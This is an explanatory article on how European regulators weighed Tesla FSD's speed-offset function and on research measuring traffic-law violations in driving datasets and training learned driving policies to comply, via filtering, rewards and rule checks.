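When RDW approved FSD, owners could set an offset of up to 50 percent above the detected speed limit. According to Traficom, Tesla gave regulators two reasons for the offset: the car may misread the limit and drive too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit may disrupt traffic where everyone else speeds. With the second reason, Tesla was asking regulators to accommodate a human habit rather than a gap in the car's knowledge. Traficom noted that speeding is very common in Finland, so it may also be very common among people who use the system.

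To support its fifth exemption, Tesla analyzed 708 moments when FSD was exceeding the detected limit in Europe. After excluding low speeds, it found that the car was going no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in 98 percent of cases. Every sample had another vehicle nearby, so the analysis can't show what FSD does on an empty road. A car also can't go faster than the one it is following for long. Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrongly detected limits, but it compared the car's speed with traffic, not with the limit actually in force.

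Sweden objected most strongly. Its transport authority criticized "allowing automated systems to systematically exceed legal speed limits" in a letter quoted in newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026). In September the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, asked the EU to reject two of FSD's speed functions. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that the offset is both illegal and unwise.

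Germany offered its support if Tesla changed the product's name and limited the offset to 10 percent. Tesla did both, and RDW approved the changes in November. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) reports that the offset will also return to zero whenever the car starts, and that other speed-related functions will be off by default. A European owner who wants to speed will have to choose to on every trip, whereas an American owner picks a driving profile in which the car may speed without the driver's confirmation.

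The smaller margin is less useful when the car misreads a sign. If it mistakes a 50 km/h road for a 30 km/h zone, the old offset would have let it drive at 45, but the new one limits it to 33. The driver then has to press the accelerator or take over.

EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. Prior (2026) counted 12 states in favor in late November, after Italy backed the system, in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. The vote may take place on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Sweden said in June that it would vote in favor only if Tesla removed the speeding function, and a 10 percent margin does not meet that condition.

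## Experiments on teaching traffic law to learned driving systems

Tesla doesn't publish its training recordings or let outsiders retrain FSD. Researchers elsewhere have worked with smaller driving models, using public recordings and simulators. This lets them count the violations in the training examples and test how changing the training affects the model's driving.

### How often people break the rules in public datasets

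The nuPlan dataset contains over 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities, and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains short scenes of the traffic around Waymo's cars in six cities. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) looked for speeding in nuPlan and also used the dataset to train a driving model. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) compared nuPlan with three other datasets. In the Waymo data, *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) measured speeding and following distance, and *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured red-light running.

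| Dataset | What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | training scenes with speeding | over 10% | Tang and colleagues |
| nuPlan | road users above 14 m/s (31 mph), whatever the limit | 1.3% | Kurenkov and colleagues |
| nuPlan | road users crossing a solid line | 0.9% | Kurenkov and colleagues |
| Waymo | freely moving drivers who kept to the speed limit | over 60% | Bogdoll and colleagues |
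| Waymo | drivers who kept a three-second gap | over 50% | Bogdoll and colleagues |
| Waymo | nine-second scenes at traffic lights in which anyone ran a red | 2.9% | Yan and colleagues |

The two speeding figures for nuPlan differ mainly because the researchers counted speeding differently. A fixed threshold of 31 mph misses a driver doing 30 in a 20 mph zone and wrongly counts one doing 40 on a 45 mph road. A whole scene is also more likely to include some speeding than a single road user is to be speeding.

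Bogdoll and colleagues excluded cars in the Waymo data that were going slower than 80 percent of the speed limit, because many of them were parked or stuck in traffic. Nearly two in five of the remaining drivers exceeded the limit. Their average score implies that the speeding drivers were about 10 percent over, or going about 38 mph in a 35 mph zone.

Violation rates also vary a lot between places. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings from Chinese intersections, has a red-light violation rate of 18 percent for motor vehicles at one intersection in Chongqing. At another intersection there, 53 percent crossed a solid line on the approach. The red-light figure may be too high because the software that extracted the violations also flagged cars that entered on yellow.

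Policies trained on such recordings do learn to speed. Tang and colleagues show a scene in which the human driver exceeded the limit, and so did two earlier planners that had learned only from human driving. It is harder to tell whether such planners speed as often as people, because the nuPlan benchmark reports a score that falls the faster and longer a car speeds, rather than how often it speeds. The model in *Plan-R1* scored 96.57 out of 100 when trained only to copy drivers. It may have lost a third of the points in one scene out of ten, which would resemble the human drivers, or all of them in one scene out of 29. We can't tell which without the human drivers' score on the same scenes.

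*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. LMDrive ran as many as 2.89 red lights per kilometer, while Transfuser ran at most 0.21. At stop signs the order was reversed, with up to 1.54 violations per kilometer for Transfuser and none for LMDrive. The red-light violations were probably errors rather than copied behavior, because most happened when the light had been red for a while, whereas people mostly run lights that have just changed. Models in CARLA also usually learn from an automated driver that stops at red lights.

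### Fine-tuning on the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, first trained a model to copy driving and then rewarded it for following parts of the UK Highway Code. The driving came from an automated agent in the CARLA simulator rather than from people. The agent planned a route, followed it with simple steering and speed controllers, and reacted to red lights and to obstacles ahead. The researchers recorded about 20,000 images of its driving in clear and rainy weather and trained the model, which has two billion parameters, to reproduce its actions.

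They then wrote three rules as formulas and logical conditions. For safe speed, the car must not exceed the lowest of four thresholds:

$$DS = \min(SL_{\text{layout}},\ SL_{\text{users}},\ SL_{\text{weather}},\ SL_{\text{visibility}})$$

The thresholds depend on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. The following distance must be at least the car's normal stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, which account for worse traffic, visibility, road and vehicle conditions. Under the third rule, the car must slow down for pedestrians and some cyclists at crossings and junctions.

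A second AI model labeled a list of statements about each image true or false, such as whether the road was wet. The driving model proposed four actions per image, and a simple physics model predicted where each would take the car. An action scored +1 for each applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke. The reward was the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus a penalty for departing from the automated agent's action.

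| Rule and condition | Compliance after copying | Compliance after rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed, clear weather | 100% | 100% |
| Safe speed, poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Safe speed, icy road | 43.6% | 100% |
| Safe following distance | 75–87%, depending on conditions | about 2–4 points higher |
| Slowing for pedestrians | 0% | 86–100%, depending on the training method |

Dagda and colleagues attribute the result on ice to demonstrations that did not always comply with the rules. This seems right, because the agent they describe reacted to red lights and obstacles but not to slippery roads, so a model that copied it accurately would drive too fast on ice. In the terms used for FSD, this is an inherited violation, although the model inherited it from a program rather than from human drivers.

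The researchers recorded in clear and rainy weather, however, so the second model probably mislabeled some wet roads as icy. The same model supplied the facts for both training and testing, so the driving model would still have scored 100 percent by slowing down on a mislabeled road.

It is also unclear how much each rule's own reward contributed. When the researchers retrained the model without the safe-speed rule in the reward, speed violations rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Failures to slow for pedestrians rose from 0 to 5.4 percent, almost as much as when the pedestrian rule itself was left out (6.1 percent). This is probably because a car can satisfy all three rules by slowing down. The most compliant version braked more often than the other two and accelerated less. The reward had no term for reaching a destination, and the test used about 3,600 recorded images instead of letting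 the model drive, so we don't know whether a car driven this way would make reasonable progress.

Following distance improved much less. Dagda and colleagues point out that the necessary gap keeps changing with the speed of the car ahead, traffic lights and road conditions, so one well-timed decision to brake isn't enough to maintain it.

### TrafficSignBench

In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) had their models drive in a simulator. They placed signs on road layouts taken from maps of Moscow and wrote an automatic checker for each of 34 signs in the Russian traffic code. The share of these signs with equivalents in other countries ranges from 84 percent in France to 100 percent in Turkey.

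A car can drive for a long time without meeting a situation in which a sign affects what it should do, so the researchers designed scenes that give it an incentive to disobey the sign. Where a sign forbids a turn, the shortest route to the destination uses that turn, but a longer lawful route is available. Where the car must yield, a line of cars arrives on the main road at the same time. The 29 types of scene, each set on 100 maps with ten variations per map, make 29,000 scenes, of which the researchers kept 5,800 for testing. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

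| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight standard planners | 2–19% | 10–35% | 1–4% | 0–1% | 2.9–9.0% |
| PlanT-2, one of the eight | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 after fine-tuning | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| Best planner with hand-written rules added | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

The standard planners had no explicit access to the sign rules, so their low scores in the first row are not as bad as they look. Without that information, a planner will take the shortest route even if it includes a forbidden turn. The scores do show that ordinary measures of driving are a poor guide to compliance, since a planner called CaRL had the best general driving score of the eight and the lowest pass rate.

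To produce examples of lawful driving, Smirnova and colleagues added hand-written constraints to all eight planners, such as hard braking before a stop line. They ran these versions through the training scenes, discarded every drive that broke the rule or missed the destination, and kept the best one or two of the rest. They then trained PlanT-2 on these drives, with each sign's identity as an input.

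PlanT-2 learned to obey these signs by imitation, after changes to the behavior it copied and the information it received. To check that it was using the signs, the researchers hid the signs' identities in 580 test scenes but left them in place as anonymous objects. The pass rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent. In the full test, the model violated the sign in 3.4 percent of scenes, and in another 24.7 percent it obeyed the sign but never reached the destination.

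The benchmark gives the planners the signs as data, so it doesn't test whether they can recognize signs in camera images. Each scene mainly tests a single rule, and the benchmark leaves out rules that have no sign.

### Four remedies compared

A developer who wants a learned policy to break fewer laws can act at different points:

| Remedy | What changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
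| Filtering demonstrations | illegal recordings leave the training data | a way to detect each violation in recordings |
| Reweighting demonstrations | lawful recordings count for more | enough lawful recordings of the same situation |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | training lowers the score of illegal plans | a simulator or other way to judge plans, and a formula for each rule |
| Separate rule check | code rejects or corrects illegal plans on the road | a formula for each rule, and correct sign readings while driving |

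Filtering out violations removes little data when they are fairly rare. If a tenth of nuPlan's scenes contain speeding, discarding them leaves nine-tenths of the data. But filtering would leave almost no stop-sign data, because Tesla's own analysis reportedly found that only 0.5 percent of drivers stop fully. The best evidence for filtering is the fine-tuned PlanT-2, but its examples came from planners with added rules, and the researchers also changed its inputs and the training weights. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering human recordings too, partly to remove measurement errors, such as vehicles in one dataset apparently travelling at nearly 100 m/s (over 220 mph).

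Reweighting keeps all the recordings but makes some count more in training. Smirnova and colleagues gave extra weight to the moments when a sign mattered and limited each family of signs to a quarter of a training batch, but how much this helped by itself is unknown. The rarer lawful driving is, the more a few drivers determine what the model learns. Full stops, for example, had weights of nearly 20,000. Neither filtering nor reweighting can teach a behavior that no recorded driver showed.

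In reinforcement learning, a driving policy tries out plans of its own and learns from the rewards they earn. In 2022 Lu and colleagues at Waymo, in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy both to copy human drivers and to earn rewards, aiming to make it safer in difficult situations. Tang and colleagues object that policies trained this way still depend heavily on human data and inherit bad habits from it. More recent work tends to train the policy in two stages, first by copying and then with rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a now-practical method for the second stage, in which the policy samples a group of plans for the same scene and learns from their scores.

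Tang and colleagues trained *Plan-R1* in this way, with rewards for staying on the road, avoiding collisions, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and making progress. They also retrained it with individual rewards removed (all scores are out of 100):

| Training | Speed-limit score | Progress score | Collision-avoidance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 96.57 | 91.64 | 94.83 |
| Copying, then all rewards | 99.45 | 91.94 | 97.32 |
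| Copying, then all rewards except speed limit | 92.29 | 98.02 | 94.83 |
| Copying, then all rewards except progress | 99.69 | 68.95 | 97.70 |

The third row shows that rewards do not automatically correct bad habits. When the model was trained with rewards but no penalty for speeding, it kept to the limit less well than when it had only copied people, because going faster earned it more reward for progress. If the developer removes the progress reward instead of the speeding penalty, the model hardly speeds but travels a much shorter distance.

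With the speed penalty included, the improvement seems reliable. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) retested *Plan-R1* on a standard set of nuPlan scenes and found that its speed-limit score rose from 0.980 to 0.996 out of 1 after reward training.

Reward training can also improve one behavior while worsening another. When Tang and colleagues used the standard training method, the speed-limit score rose to 99.65 but the collision-avoidance score fell by about one point. The method rescales scores within each group of plans, so small differences in comfort between safe plans counted about as much as a rare collision. Removing this rescaling fixed the problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists more general difficulties: rewards that come too rarely to learn from, behavior that doesn't carry over from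 simulation to real roads, and a lack of safety guarantees.

A separate rule check needs no retraining. The constraints that Smirnova and colleagues added to their planners work much like such a check. They raised CaRL's pass rate from 2.9 to 80.0 percent and PlanT-2's from 5.9 to 67.3 percent. But the added code had exact information about which rule applied in each scene. A real car would have to work that out from its cameras and map, and someone would have to write and maintain the code for every rule.

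For a simple numerical rule such as a speed cap, a check on the planned path is probably the best of the four, since an engineer can read and fix it. Lawful demonstrations and rewards look more promising than a path check for yielding, where the right action depends on what other people are about to do.

### Conflicts, exceptions and misread signs

Filtering, penalties and rule checks all require someone to turn the law into rules a computer can test, but the law is often vague. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) encoded German rules for dual carriageways and found gaps in the legal definitions. It also compared recorded traffic with the encoded rules and found that human drivers broke them to varying degrees.

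When a traffic law gives no exact number, researchers choose their own. German law requires a driver to leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. Bogdoll and colleagues turned this into a three-second gap, so a driver who left 2.8 seconds counts as a violator but may have broken no law. Likewise, the model that scored 100 percent for safe speed in the Highway Code experiment satisfied a particular formula, but a court might judge some of the same driving differently.

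Rules can also conflict. If another driver cuts in, the gap ahead is suddenly too short. Braking hard restores the gap but may cause a rear-end crash. With a reward formula, the developer has to settle such conflicts by choosing a weight for each goal.

Lawful exceptions are even harder to teach. Suppose a reward subtracts one point for every second of delay and 60 points for crossing a solid center line. The car will cross whenever doing so saves more than a minute. It sensibly goes around a truck that will block the lane for ten minutes, and it stays behind a slow car that delays it by 20 seconds. But it also waits behind a truck that will leave in 45 seconds, even though passing may be lawful, and it drives down the oncoming lane to get past a ten-minute traffic jam. Changing the penalty changes how much delay makes the car cross, but doesn't teach it what makes a crossing lawful.

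NAVSIM v2, a widely used benchmark, scores a car's driving and then makes exceptions based on what the recorded human driver did. *CodeWAM* (2026) describes the benchmark's test for driving in an oncoming lane outside intersections. A car that travels less than 2 meters in that lane within one second gets full marks, and one that travels 6 meters or more gets zero. A car creeping around a truck at 4 mph is therefore never penalized, while one traveling at 30 mph gets zero after about half a second.

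If the person in the recording also scored zero on this test, the policy gets full marks. Otherwise its own score stands. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that this avoids penalizing a policy for a false alarm. The rule handles the parked truck well, because the person in the recording went around it too. But it also gives full marks to a policy that crosses the line where an impatient driver did, and a test of traffic law should catch that kind of copying. A developer who used this score as a reward would be treating a violation as acceptable wherever the person in the recording also committed it.

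A penalty also depends on reading the sign or signal correctly. In the original Waymo data, 15.7 percent of the scenes at traffic lights seem to contain a red-light violation. Yan and colleagues thought this rate implausibly high and suspected the labels. They inferred the color of each light from the combinations of green lights that the intersection allows and from how the cars moved, since a car crossing the stop line at speed probably has a green light. The rate then fell to 2.9 percent.

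If the corrected figure is about right, at least four in five of the apparent violations were labeling errors, and a developer who penalized all of them would mostly be penalizing people for driving through green lights. The corrected figure could also be wrong, because the method assumes that most drivers obey the light and may count a real violation at speed as evidence of a green light. In a simulated intersection, where the researchers knew the true colors, the method identified 96 to 98 percent of them correctly.

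### Applying the results to FSD

None of these experiments tested FSD, so their violation rates can't be used to estimate FSD's. For example, the Highway Code model's poor results on supposedly icy roads don't mean that FSD speeds on ice. The model in *Plan-R1* has about five million parameters and receives the positions of other road users as data, while FSD works from camera images. Tesla also has far more recordings to choose from and says that it selects good driving.

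The experiments also don't show which remedies Tesla uses. Elluswamy has confirmed that Tesla penalizes collisions in simulation, but he hasn't confirmed whether it penalizes speeding. This matters because, in the *Plan-R1* ablation, reward training reduced speeding only when the reward included the speed limit. Tesla could test FSD in its own simulator on scenes like those in TrafficSignBench, but it doesn't appear to have published any such results.
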